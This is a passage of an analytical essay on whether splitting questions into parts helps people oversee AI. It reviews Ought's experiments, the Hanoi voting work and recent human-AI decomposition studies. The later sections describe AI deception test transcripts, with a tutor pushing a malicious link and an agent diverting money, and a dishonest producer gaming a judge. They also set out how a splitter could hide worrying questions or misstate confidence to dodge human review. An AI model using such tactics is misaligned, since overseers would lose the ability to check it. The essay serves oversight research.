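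This could go on forever, since the person who receives the request might also ask how to split it. In practice, it stops because each tree has a limited budget of questions. Ought also describes a more thorough version, meta-execution, in which a second tree of people works out each step that a single person would otherwise choose. But the people in the second tree have to choose their own steps, so the scheme "still bottoms out at H", the human.

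The regress ends well if it reaches a question that is easier than the original. The drug-trial committee could ask what kinds of mistake make a trial look better than it is. That question is the same for every trial and textbooks cover it. A good answer would include switching the outcome after seeing the results. Ought suggests letting people in the tree look things up, so one of them could find this answer and the rest could reuse it. But if nobody has written the answer down and no one in the tree knows it, asking another copy won't help much. Harth adds that a person would want to keep asking for better splits as they work, but that later requests are hard to write because they must include everything the person has already worked out.

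The person answering doesn't have to see the whole question. Ought's schemes use pointers, labels that stand for pieces of text and that a person can open or pass on unopened. For example, someone asked to summarise a book can read just the first few sentences and pass the rest to someone else. In meta-execution, even a short question can become a chain of pointers to single words and letters. *Universality and security amplification* argues that this could let people answer a question without any one of them considering anything as complex as the question itself. It might also protect them from text that would confuse or manipulate a reader, because no one person sees all of it.

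However, this makes it harder to notice a bad split, because doing so usually requires comparing the parts with the whole, and under this scheme nobody may ever see the whole. Ought acknowledges that a tree can fail in this way even when no one in it makes a visible mistake. It suggests letting people ask questions about the tree itself, such as how much of the budget went to each kind of work. But Ought worries that this is circular, because if the people in a tree could reason well about a large computation, they might already be able to solve the original problem, and if they couldn't, they might be unable to find the tree's mistakes.

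Another of Ought's ideas deals more directly with Harth's objection. Each question starts with the answer "I don't know" and stays open, so other people can later revise its subquestions and its answer. This allows many more rounds of asking and learning. But someone, or some rule, has to decide which part of the tree needs attention next, and the more people contribute, the more likely one of them is to make a serious mistake.

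### Larger trees and learned strategies

Defenders also say that experiments with a handful of people reveal little about the trees that amplification is meant to imitate. If each person asks two subquestions, after about 100 rounds of training the model imitates a tree of roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. A tree that large might not need insight, because it could try a vast number of splits and keep the good ones.

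A tree that searches many splits must still tell the sound ones from the unsound ones. Suppose it tries a million splits and only one is sound. If its sufficiency check wrongly approves just 1% of the unsound splits, about 10,000 of them will pass along with the sound one. A larger search makes this worse, because each additional candidate is another chance for an unsound split to pass. A large search can therefore replace a clever splitter only if the check hardly ever approves an unsound split.

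Wentworth has a different objection to relying on size. Each person in a large enough tree could act as a single transistor, so that together they could run any computer program. The reason for trusting the tree's answers was that each person judged a meaningful question, and in this case nobody would. He also points out that organisations' problems tend to get worse as they grow, and that you can defend almost any idea by saying that things will be different at a size no one has tried.

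A more modest version of the same reply relies on learned strategies. People get better at splitting questions with practice, and a research team could work out good splits for common kinds of question, test them, and put them in a manual for everyone in the tree to follow. This is plausible, and a checklist for reading drug trials works in roughly this way. But the team would then be doing much of the choosing in advance, so it would need to have foreseen the kinds of question that will come up.

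### Would copies of one AI coordinate better?

People in an organisation differ in their goals, skills and vocabularies, but copies of one AI model would use words in the same way and, if training went well, have the same goals. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of large organisations to their members' conflicting interests, so removing the conflict might remove much of the inefficiency. Copies can also learn an elaborate way of working together once, whereas each new employee has to learn it separately.

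Wentworth accepts the last point, and thinks that if it is the reason to expect HCH to beat existing institutions, researchers should build their proposals around it and test it on people. He is less impressed by shared goals, because he has worked in startups of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Much of what goes wrong between a lawyer and a client is misunderstanding, so copies of one person would probably be better at passing work to one another. But they would be no better at noticing what they had all missed. If one copy of a committee member wouldn't think to look up a trial's registered outcome, the others probably wouldn't either, so a hundred copies agreeing on a list of questions would be little better evidence than one. An argument that fools one copy is also likely to fool the rest.

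### Losing answers and accepting wrong ones

All of these replies leave some chance of a bad split, and how much that matters depends on the sufficiency check. If the check is reliable, meaning that it never approves an unsound split, the worst a poor splitter can do is leave questions unanswered, because the person checking sees that the subquestions wouldn't settle the matter and rejects them. Nobody had to trust Cole, because if he had written two wrong factors on the board, anyone could have found the error by multiplying them. People need to trust the check rather than whoever chose the split, so they can accept splits from anyone, including an AI system they suspect of wanting to mislead them.

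If the check sometimes approves unsound splits, the quality of the splitter affects whether the answers are correct. To see how much, suppose a splitter proposes one split per question and the check approves 90% of the sound ones.

| Proposed splits that are sound | Questions answered if the check catches every unsound split | Approved splits that are unsound if the check misses 1 in 10 | Approved splits that are unsound if it misses half |
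|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% | 83% |

With a perfect check, replacing the best splitter with the worst cuts the share of questions answered from 81% to 9%, but no unsound split gets through. With a check that misses one unsound split in ten, the same change raises the share of approved splits that are unsound from about 1% to half. Some unsound splits will still lead to the right answer by luck. But a splitter trying to deceive would propose the unsound splits the check is most likely to miss, so a miss rate measured on honest mistakes would be too low for that splitter.

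Leaving questions unanswered can also cause problems. A hospital has to decide about the drug even if nobody can find a good way to assess the trial. In iterated amplification, the model learns from answers that people assemble, so its training stalls if they can't split the harder questions. A splitter can also mislead by choosing which questions to leave unanswered. For example, an AI system reviewing its own safety could offer sound splits only for questions with reassuring answers, so people would get correct answers but miss the worrying ones.

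Wentworth's argument covers both kinds of failure. People in a relay who make no progress on a programming problem get no answer, while people who split a problem and miss a crucial consideration may accept a wrong one. The examples he concedes are all easy to test. A buyer can measure a bolt against its specification, a factory can switch on the finished machine, and a mathematician can check each step of a proof. In each case, someone can catch a bad split even if they couldn't have thought of a good one.

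Even in mathematics, though, checking that the parts are sufficient can be harder than checking the parts themselves. Harth gives a proof that repeating a certain kind of operation on a seven-dimensional space never reduces everything to zero. One step is that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a school student can verify. The last step is that the earlier ones together prove the theorem, and verifying it requires knowing what the theorem's technical terms mean. Mathematicians can define those terms exactly and have a computer check the step, so the difficulty is manageable.

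The check is likely to be reliable, then, when exact rules connect the parts to the whole, as in arithmetic, formal proofs and counting primes, or when someone can test the assembled result. Computer programs are an intermediate case, because running a program shows whether it passes its tests but not whether the tests cover everything its users need. The check is less likely to be reliable for the drug trial, because judging whether four questions are enough requires knowing what else can go wrong with a trial. The same is true for the question of whether an AI system is safe. The city could eventually test a transit design by building it and watching what happens, but until then the planners would have to rely on their judgment that the list of subquestions was complete.

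## What happens when a person chooses the split?

In most experiments where task decomposition has worked well, a person had chosen a good split beforehand. Those experiments mainly tested how well people or models answered the parts. In a few other experiments, people had to find the split as they went along, and they did much worse.

### Splits written into a program

In the 2018 amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a hand-written program chose every split. In one of the five puzzles, a table gives a value of −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the task is to find the total value of the strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star stands for either digit. Sixteen strings match this pattern. Replacing the first star with 0 or 1 gives two patterns that match eight strings each, and their totals add up to the answer.

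Choosing this split takes no insight, because it is sound whatever the table contains and a person can write it down without looking at the table. The model that learned to imitate the program's splits was never given the whole table either.

The rest of the task was still hard. The main model had no answer key, and it had to find shortcuts because working through the splits one by one is inefficient for all five puzzles. It succeeded, using about twice as much computing per question as training on correct answers would have. This is good evidence that amplification can work when every split is sound, but the program had removed all the difficulty of choosing a split.

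### Strangers who split the work as they go

In *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) recruited workers from an online marketplace for small paid jobs and asked them to break larger jobs into steps and carry out those steps. Their system, Turkomatic, let the person who set the job (the requester) watch the plan develop, change it, or ask for a step to be redone. The workers were only partly successful when they planned without supervision, and the results improved substantially when the requester stepped in.

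The requester could repair a plan because they knew what the job was for and could recognise a good result. Someone overseeing work beyond human scale may know what the work is for but be unable to recognise a good result, so Turkomatic's supervised results probably overstate how well supervision would work at that scale.

The relay experiment that Wentworth cites gave players even less guidance. In late 2018, Ought recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing a program. Each player worked for ten minutes on a shared document and shared code, then handed the work to someone who had never seen the problem. Nobody split the problem in advance. Each player had to read the notes, make some progress and work out what the next player should do.

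The players in Ought's relay started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The work was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five players. Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, so it concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

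Players often ran out of time before they understood the problem. One participant described opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had found a good subquestion and left it as a clear, self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

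Some jobs could not be split this way. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made a lot of progress. But one line of the code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a mistake like this requires understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

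The relay is weak evidence against task decomposition. Most players worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to develop good strategies, and a relay doesn't allow people to work on separate branches at the same time. But it shows how much players depended on whoever last decided what to do next.

### Splitters who already knew the answer

In its next experiments, Ought let people who knew the material choose the split. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes one of these experiments. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the employee then built a tree to support the claim, with subclaims under it and short quotations under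 each subclaim. Another person who had read the review added quotations that counted against each step.

Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others did a sufficiency check, judging whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

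These splitters were in the position of Harth's professor rather than his student, and had about as much help as anyone could have. They had read the whole text and knew the answer, and Ought told them to write claims that a tree of this size would support well.

For each type of tree, Ought chose the passing mark that let through the most true claims while keeping false ones rare.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims that passed | False claims that passed |
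|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges who saw only fragments screened out nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Adding a layer of subclaims made little difference. These results look better than they should because Ought set the passing thresholds after seeing the data. Under a simpler rule, where a step passes if about three quarters of its judges think it more likely right than wrong, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely.

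Ought then reviewed each mistake and found that in eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's political statements, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these look convincing, but he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttals couldn't point this out because they could only quote the review, and no single quotation showed the gap.

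In eight of the 12 cases where a true claim failed, mistakes by the person who wrote the claim, the subclaims or the quotations contributed substantially. So at least a third of the 24 trees for true claims had a serious fault, even though the people who built them knew the answer and had chosen the question.

In other cases, the splitter had few useful quotations to choose from. Ebert could make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without praising it in any one sentence, so no short quotation would support the claim that he liked it. Ought hoped that larger trees would help with this but did not test them.

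This was a small exploratory experiment, and Ought lists many of its flaws, including that its own staff wrote the claims. That probably made the trees better than a stranger's. But the judges might have done better with clearer instructions, and fuller rebuttals could have pointed out the missing evidence.

### One instruction, followed a million times

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, choose every one of those moves correctly. Earlier systems that attempted the whole puzzle at once went wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

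Their system made a separate request to the model for each move. Each request contained the previous move, the current position of the discs and the same strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disc, move it one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

The model had to apply this rule once and report the new position. The researchers had therefore supplied the whole split, including the order of the steps and what each had to pass to the next.

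The difficulty that remained was avoiding slips. The model made roughly one mistake per thousand moves, so it would almost certainly fail if it answered each step only once. The researchers asked for several answers and accepted the first to get *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing all *s* steps without error is

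(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For *p* = 0.999 and a million steps, this gives the following chances.

| Required lead in votes | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required an answer to lead by three votes. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted because these were more likely to be wrong. Mistakes weren't entirely independent, though. One step took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading a stack of discs from the wrong end.

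Voting can correct mistakes in following the rule, but not a mistake in the rule itself. The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, following the same instructions correctly for all 2,097,151 moves would leave the tower on the wrong peg. Voting wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every answer would be right for the question asked, so someone would have to check the pegs at the end to find it.

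Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, working out how to do a task, from execution, and say that they tested only execution. They add that language models usually suggest the same strategy when not given one, so finding it was not the hard part of this puzzle. They would also like models to choose the steps and vote on them, but they tried this only on multiplying five- or six-digit numbers, where arithmetic also determines how to combine the parts.

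### Criteria that came with the test

Another recent success involves judging work against long lists of criteria. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) compared one AI judge that assessed every criterion at once with sharding, in which several copies of the judge each assessed a few. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the verdicts agreed with those of human experts. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

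One set of tests used PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. For one submission with 116 criteria, the separate judges scored 0.79 and the single judge scored 0.60. The separate judges scored between 0.73 and 0.79 regardless of the number of criteria. Giving the single judge as much computing as all the separate judges combined didn't help, so the gain came from dividing the work. The judge in these tests was Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model.

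Akinwande and colleagues decided only how to share existing criteria among the judges. PaperBench's developers had written its criteria with help from the researchers who wrote the original papers, and a second set of tests, on legal documents, came with professional marking schemes. Sharing out a fixed list of criteria is much easier than deciding what the criteria should be, because any split covers the whole list.

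Their measure couldn't detect a missing criterion either. It compares the judge's verdict on each criterion with an expert's. If the developers had forgotten something essential, there would be no expert verdict on it, and the score would not drop. A kappa of 0.79 therefore shows that the judges applied the list much as experts did, but not whether the list covers everything that matters.

A third set of tests is close to the hospital committee's problem. It uses 22 standard questions that specialists in medical evidence developed for judging whether a trial's results are biased, and a fixed rule for combining the answers. Some of the questions are about whether the investigators chose which result to report after seeing the data, which is close to the question the committee forgot. The committee could have used this list without knowing much about how trials go wrong, because the specialists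 had already worked out what to check.

The questions were good, but they were still hard to answer. Across 187 trials, the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.34 when it answered all 22 questions at once and 0.42 when it answered them one at a time. Dividing the questions made little difference for stronger models, which scored between about 0.37 and 0.47 either way. Each part was small but still required judgments about methods on which models and experts often disagreed.

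Smaller pieces were not always better either. In one comparison on PaperBench, judges scored 0.86 when they took 32 criteria at a time and 0.73 when they took one at a time. Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking single criteria into smaller checks. This helped on one set of tests whose criteria divided naturally into checkable pieces, but made no difference or lowered scores on most of the others.

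They also tested a dishonest producer. An AI model wrote eight reports on the same piece of work, each arguing that it met every criterion, and submitted whichever one the judge rated most favorably. On one submission, the single judge went from accepting 8% of the unmet criteria to accepting 30%, while the separate judges accepted only 4%. But the producer could not change the list of criteria. A dishonest splitter could leave out the criteria that the work fails, so the judges would never check them.

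### How to test the choice itself

The million-step puzzle and the marking experiments are strong evidence that models can answer a great many parts reliably when someone has supplied a good split, but almost no evidence about whether people can find one. Turkomatic comes closest to testing this, because the same kind of job was planned both with and without the requester's help. But requesters could also step in while workers were carrying out the plan, so the better results may not all have come from better splits.

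A more direct test would give the same question to several people, ask each to split it, and then have the same models answer all the parts. This would be easier now than in 2018, because models can answer simple parts almost perfectly with enough votes, so a wrong answer to the whole would nearly always come from the split. The researchers would need to know the right answers, so they would have to use questions that specialists can answer but the people choosing the splits cannot.

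## What happens when an AI model chooses the split?

Language models already split many tasks, because a list of subtasks that people write in advance can't fit every question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) survey methods that split tasks in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* and find that letting the model choose the split suits tasks with no standard structure, but that the model may skip a necessary subtask or add irrelevant steps. A skipped subtask matters more when the split is for oversight, because people will judge the parts the model lists and may not look further.

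*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model chose how to split the task and people answered some of the parts.

### The experiment

The splitter was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It handled each question in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks.
2. It answered each subtask and stated its confidence in the answer, from 0 to 1.
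3. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8. They could also correct or comment on the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers, its own and theirs, into an answer to the original question.

The aim was to use people's time only where the model was unsure. On average, GPT-5-mini split each question into 8.86 subquestions and sent 1.77 of them (20%) to people. Its mean confidence was 0.94 on the subquestions it kept and 0.55 on those it sent. The model chose the subquestions, answered most of them and combined the answers, and no one was assigned to check that the subquestions were sufficient.

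The questions came from public tests, including ones on looking up facts, understanding long stories, solving puzzles and deciding whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tried the method on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, since human help should matter most there. They used some of these to set up their analysis and reported results on the other 122. The 59 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The table shows the percentage of questions that the majority of participants got right, with and without the model's split, and the model's score when it answered each question whole.

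| Test | Questions | People alone | People with the model's split | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (chains of facts) | 20 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 18.2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
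| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1 | 0 | 85.7 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100 | 0 | 75.0 |
| All | 122 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 |

People got 43 of the 122 questions right alone and 36 with the model's splits. This doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim, in their introduction, that splitting improved people's accuracy on these questions. The whole drop came from the 17 deception questions, where the number of right answers fell from nine to none. On the other 105 questions, it rose from 34 to 36.

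### Where the model's splits helped

FACTS Search is the clearest success. A typical question is which politician joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Each fact can be looked up separately, so the question is easy to split. The model could also identify which facts it lacked, and it sent 48.6% of the subtasks to people, who could search the web. The model and people together did better than either did alone, though on 20 questions a ten-point gain is only two more right answers.

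The 25-point gain on QuALITY is harder to credit to people, because the model sent them only 0.5% of the subtasks. Xu and colleagues think the splits helped by directing attention to the right passages. But the score matches the model's score alone, so the gain may only show that the model reads long stories better than hurried participants do.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the 18-point gain came from two right answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles. The subtasks gave people something specific to look up. But another group, who saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, also scored 18.2%, so the split may not explain the gain.

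On GPQA Diamond, the number of right answers fell from six to one. The one right answer was on a chemistry problem in which one reaction followed another, so the steps made natural subtasks. The other problems required the solver to fit several constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and what its spectrum shows. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, sent nothing to people, and still reached the wrong answer. The fall may be exaggerated, because the right answer was always listed first and people working alone may have picked the first option too often.

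In some logic puzzles from BIG-Bench, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00. No subtask covered the hard part of the puzzle, which is working out which statements could be true together. The model did that step when it recombined the answers, and no person saw it.

### Splits that lost the question

The Hidden Agenda transcripts come from tests in which an AI assistant acted as a helpful tutor while following a secret instruction. Participants had to decide whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, the assistant talks about gardening and tries to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task of judging this transcript into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which plants to use as groundcover and how to keep cats away. None was about the link or the assistant's behaviour.

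SHADE-Arena tests whether an AI agent can secretly do a harmful task while doing the ordinary task its user requested. In one transcript, the agent moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced fourteen subtasks for this transcript, on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, but none about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious. It was confident about all fourteen, so it sent none to people.

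No answer to these subtasks could have led to the right verdict. In the first case, if an expert gardener had corrected all ten answers, that would only have improved the gardening advice the model combined. In the second case, the model asked people nothing. The confidence threshold couldn't help either, because it depends on how sure the model is of its answers, and a question the model never asks has no confidence score. Participants saw the original question and could comment on any subtask, so one of them could have ignored the split and typed a warning beside a question about cats.

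The model could often recognise the deception before it split the question. When it judged the same 17 transcripts whole, it was right about 14 of them. After splitting, it was wrong about all 17, which is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Answering "not suspicious" every time would have been right for any honest transcripts among the 17, and about a third of the full sets were honest. The recombined answers may not have been verdicts on the assistant. For example, a summary of gardening advice would count as wrong whether or not the tutor was honest.

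The splits for Web of Lies came closer. In these transcripts, an assistant may try to persuade a user of something false, and the model included subtasks for checking the false claim. The two subtasks it sent to people were about sources and other possible motives, but neither was about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Xu and colleagues blame their instructions to the model, which led it to split up the subject of each conversation instead of the judgment they wanted. They propose sorting questions by type first. For questions about deception, the new instructions would have the model ask whether the assistant's behaviour in each section matched its stated goal. Every split would also have to include the step that decides the final answer. This would probably help, but someone would need to know in advance what kind of question was coming and what to ask about it. Yang and colleagues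 call this a hybrid approach, in which people supply an outline and the model fills in the details, so a person again makes the most important part of the choice.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The percentages are weak evidence about AI models in general. Xu and colleagues tested one small model with one set of instructions, and most of the tests had fewer than 20 questions. The participants weren't specialists, which matters for graduate-level science. The questions were the ones where the model was least confident, which probably made it look worse than it would on ordinary questions, and a model that struggles with a question may also split it badly. Xu and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with corrected instructions.

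The paper also contradicts itself on an important detail. It describes participants seeing the model's proposed answer to each subtask when it explains the method, but answering the subtasks without seeing the model's answers when it discusses the results. It uses the second version to explain why people given splits didn't seem to copy the model's mistakes, whereas people who saw its two most likely answers did. If participants did see the answers to the subtasks, that explanation fails.

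The two deception cases are stronger evidence than the percentages, because ten gardening questions would be an unsound way to judge a tutor's honesty even in a large and careful study. The cases show that a model can be confident about every part of a split that entirely misses the original question. They don't show how often this would happen with a better model or better instructions.

### Stating the objective first

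*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a partial answer based on 3,957 questions and 416 participants. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a fast model from Google, split the questions. Its instructions now required it to state the overall objective before splitting a question and to explain how each subtask related to that objective. It also now answered each subtask several times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. People saw its confident answers already filled in, which they could edit, and blank boxes for the rest.

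The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for their final evaluation, for some of the eight tests and for all eight together.

| Test | Questions | People alone | People with the model's split | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 106 | about 61 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Liar's Bench (deception) | 371 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
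| FACTS Search (chains of facts) | 240 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 89.2 |
| CulturalBench (knowledge of cultures) | 1,227 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Attune (which reply a user preferred) | 412 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| All eight tests | 3,163 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 64.9 |

People with the model's splits were right about 76 of 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, while earlier participants had been right about none of six. The new instructions may explain much of the difference, but the model and the interface also changed. The earlier improvement on FACTS Search did not recur, and people did slightly worse there with the splits than without them. Across all eight tests, splitting raised people's accuracy by about two points.

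Along with that small gain, there was a change in which questions people got right. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong when it answered them whole, people were right 36.2% of the time alone but only 21.8% of the time with the model's splits. The splits therefore made people less accurate when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is most useful. On questions the model got right, the splits raised people's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. People had moved towards the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

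One reason is that people had little left to do except review the model's work. On CulturalBench, the model filled in the answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks.

The model's choice of subquestions may also have steered participants. In one example from Attune, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Participants chose between two replies from an AI assistant. Reply A engaged with the user's point, and reply B opened with generic reassurance. The user had preferred A, and all three people working alone chose A. Gemini's first subquestion was which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation", and another was which reply was better overall. Gemini had filled in B for both. All three people who saw this split chose B.

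The first subquestion made reassurance the criterion for a good reply, and the last was the original question with the model's answer already filled in. But Shi and colleagues chose this example from those where assistance had changed people's answers most. Three other people also chose B after seeing candidate answers from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no split. Seeing an AI model's view of the replies might have been enough to persuade people.

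Splitting can also mislead people when the model knows the answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after an unnamed Danish film producer. Gemini's own answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct. But people saw its subquestions, not its final answer, and three people each received a different split. One split started from a producer born in 1909, another from one born in 1863, and the third from someone born in 1839. Each person ended up with a different wrong director. The clues identify someone only when taken together, so looking for the producer first meant guessing among many producers.

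These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because Shi and colleagues collected each group's answers in a separate study and can't show that the groups were alike. The model had no web search when it split the tasks, but the model working alone could search on FACTS Search and CulturalBench. Both teams used models well short of the strongest available. Stronger models would probably write better subquestions, but people might also defer to them more.

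### Where model-made splits work well

The best evidence for model-made splits comes from tasks that break up naturally. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) let Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B split problems into subproblems, split those again, and stop when it judged a piece small enough to solve directly. One task was to take a certain letter from each word in a list and join the letters.

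The model could also make one subproblem depend on another. For example, to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, it could label the first subproblem P-1 and write the second as "reverse the result of P-1". A program then solved them in the right order. The model was given each subproblem without the history of the larger problem, so the splitter had to include in each one everything needed to solve it.

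Splitting was worthwhile only for longer lists. It began to outperform the alternatives between 20 and 50 words when the model had seen worked examples of the letter task, and between 10 and 20 words when it had seen only examples of other kinds of task. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues gave the competing methods a similar amount of computing, so the advantage of splitting didn't come just from using more.

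An example with invented numbers shows why there is a crossover. Suppose a model handles a 5-word list correctly 99% of the time, a 10-word list 95% of the time and a 50-word list 30% of the time. Suppose also that it splits a list correctly 95% of the time and merges the results correctly just as often. If it cuts the 50-word list into ten pieces, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 82%, compared with 30% for the whole list. If it cuts the 10-word list into two pieces, its chance is 0.99² × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88%, compared with 95% for the whole list. Splitting adds two steps that can go wrong, so it helps only when the whole task is hard enough. GPT-5-mini's results on the deception transcripts fit this pattern, since it did well on the whole task but lost the question when it split the task.

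Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the success of splitting, solving and merging separately, which helps someone decide whether to trust a splitter. However, they tested it on lists, which can be divided in almost any way as long as no word is lost. The results show that a model can apply this kind of split to a task it has seen no examples of, but they give little evidence about whether it can work out what a drug trial's verdict depends on.

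An older argument for letting models choose the split is about honesty more than accuracy. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that splitting questions made a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written steps were more likely to be the ones that led to its answer. Xu and colleagues still cite this result, but only for cases where the split works well. Faithful reasoning would help an overseer find a bad step, but not a missing one. GPT-5-mini could have answered its ten gardening questions with perfectly faithful reasoning without revealing the link.

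### Training a splitter on people's approval

Neither Xu's team nor Shi's trained its model to make better splits. A developer who wanted to do so might reward the model whenever a person approved of the final answer, since approval is easy to collect. The reward would then depend partly on which subquestions the model chose to show the person.

Suppose a model reviews drug trials and can include or leave out the question of whether the investigators reported the outcome they had registered. The investigators switched outcomes in one trial out of five, and the drug doesn't work in those trials but does in the rest. Reviewers approve 90% of the model's answers when all the parts agree. When one part conflicts with the others, they are less sure and approve 70%.

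| Split | Answers that are right | Answers that reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the question about the registered outcome | 100% | 86% |
| Leaves it out | 80% | 90% |

The model would earn more reward by leaving the question out, even though this makes one answer in five wrong. It wouldn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce the splits that reviewers liked. The incomplete split would have no advantage if reviewers approved answers with conflicting parts as readily as others, and training would favour the complete split if they trusted such answers more.

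The results from Shi and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how well approval separates right answers from wrong ones. If all their questions had been yes-or-no, anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer would have been right. On that assumption, people working alone would have approved about 78% of Gemini's right answers and 64% of its wrong ones, a difference of 14 points. People given its splits would have approved about 89% and 78%, a difference of 11 points. Gemini would have received more approval overall, but that approval would have been a slightly weaker sign that its answers were right. These figures are only illustrative, because many of the questions weren't yes-or-no. Shi and colleagues also conclude more generally that feedback from people who repeat a model's mistakes may reward those mistakes.

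Training could also affect which parts people answer. In Xu and colleagues' pipeline, people must answer a subtask only if the model's stated confidence is below 0.8, and they can leave the others unchanged. If people's answers to certain subtasks tended to lower the final approval, a model could get more reward by stating a confidence of 0.85 on those subtasks so people could skip them. Measuring confidence by how often the model's repeated answers agree, as Shi and colleagues did, removes the incentive to misstate it, but doesn't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

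A developer could instead have people judge each part and build the reward from their verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues consider this as a way to train an agent on work that people find hard to judge, but object that the subtasks will still require judgment. If the model chooses the split, the reward also can't penalise it for leaving out a part, because people judge only the parts it includes.

The most direct remedy is to reward correct answers on questions whose answers are already known. In the drug-trial example, the complete split would then earn 100% and the incomplete one 80%. But the model would also have to split questions well when nobody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on a stand-in task is safe only if success on it reliably indicates success on the real task, and if that success carries over to the conditions in which people use the system. A model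 trained to split factual lookups might learn mainly to list facts to look up. Given a transcript of an agent stealing money, it could again produce fourteen questions about the spreadsheet.

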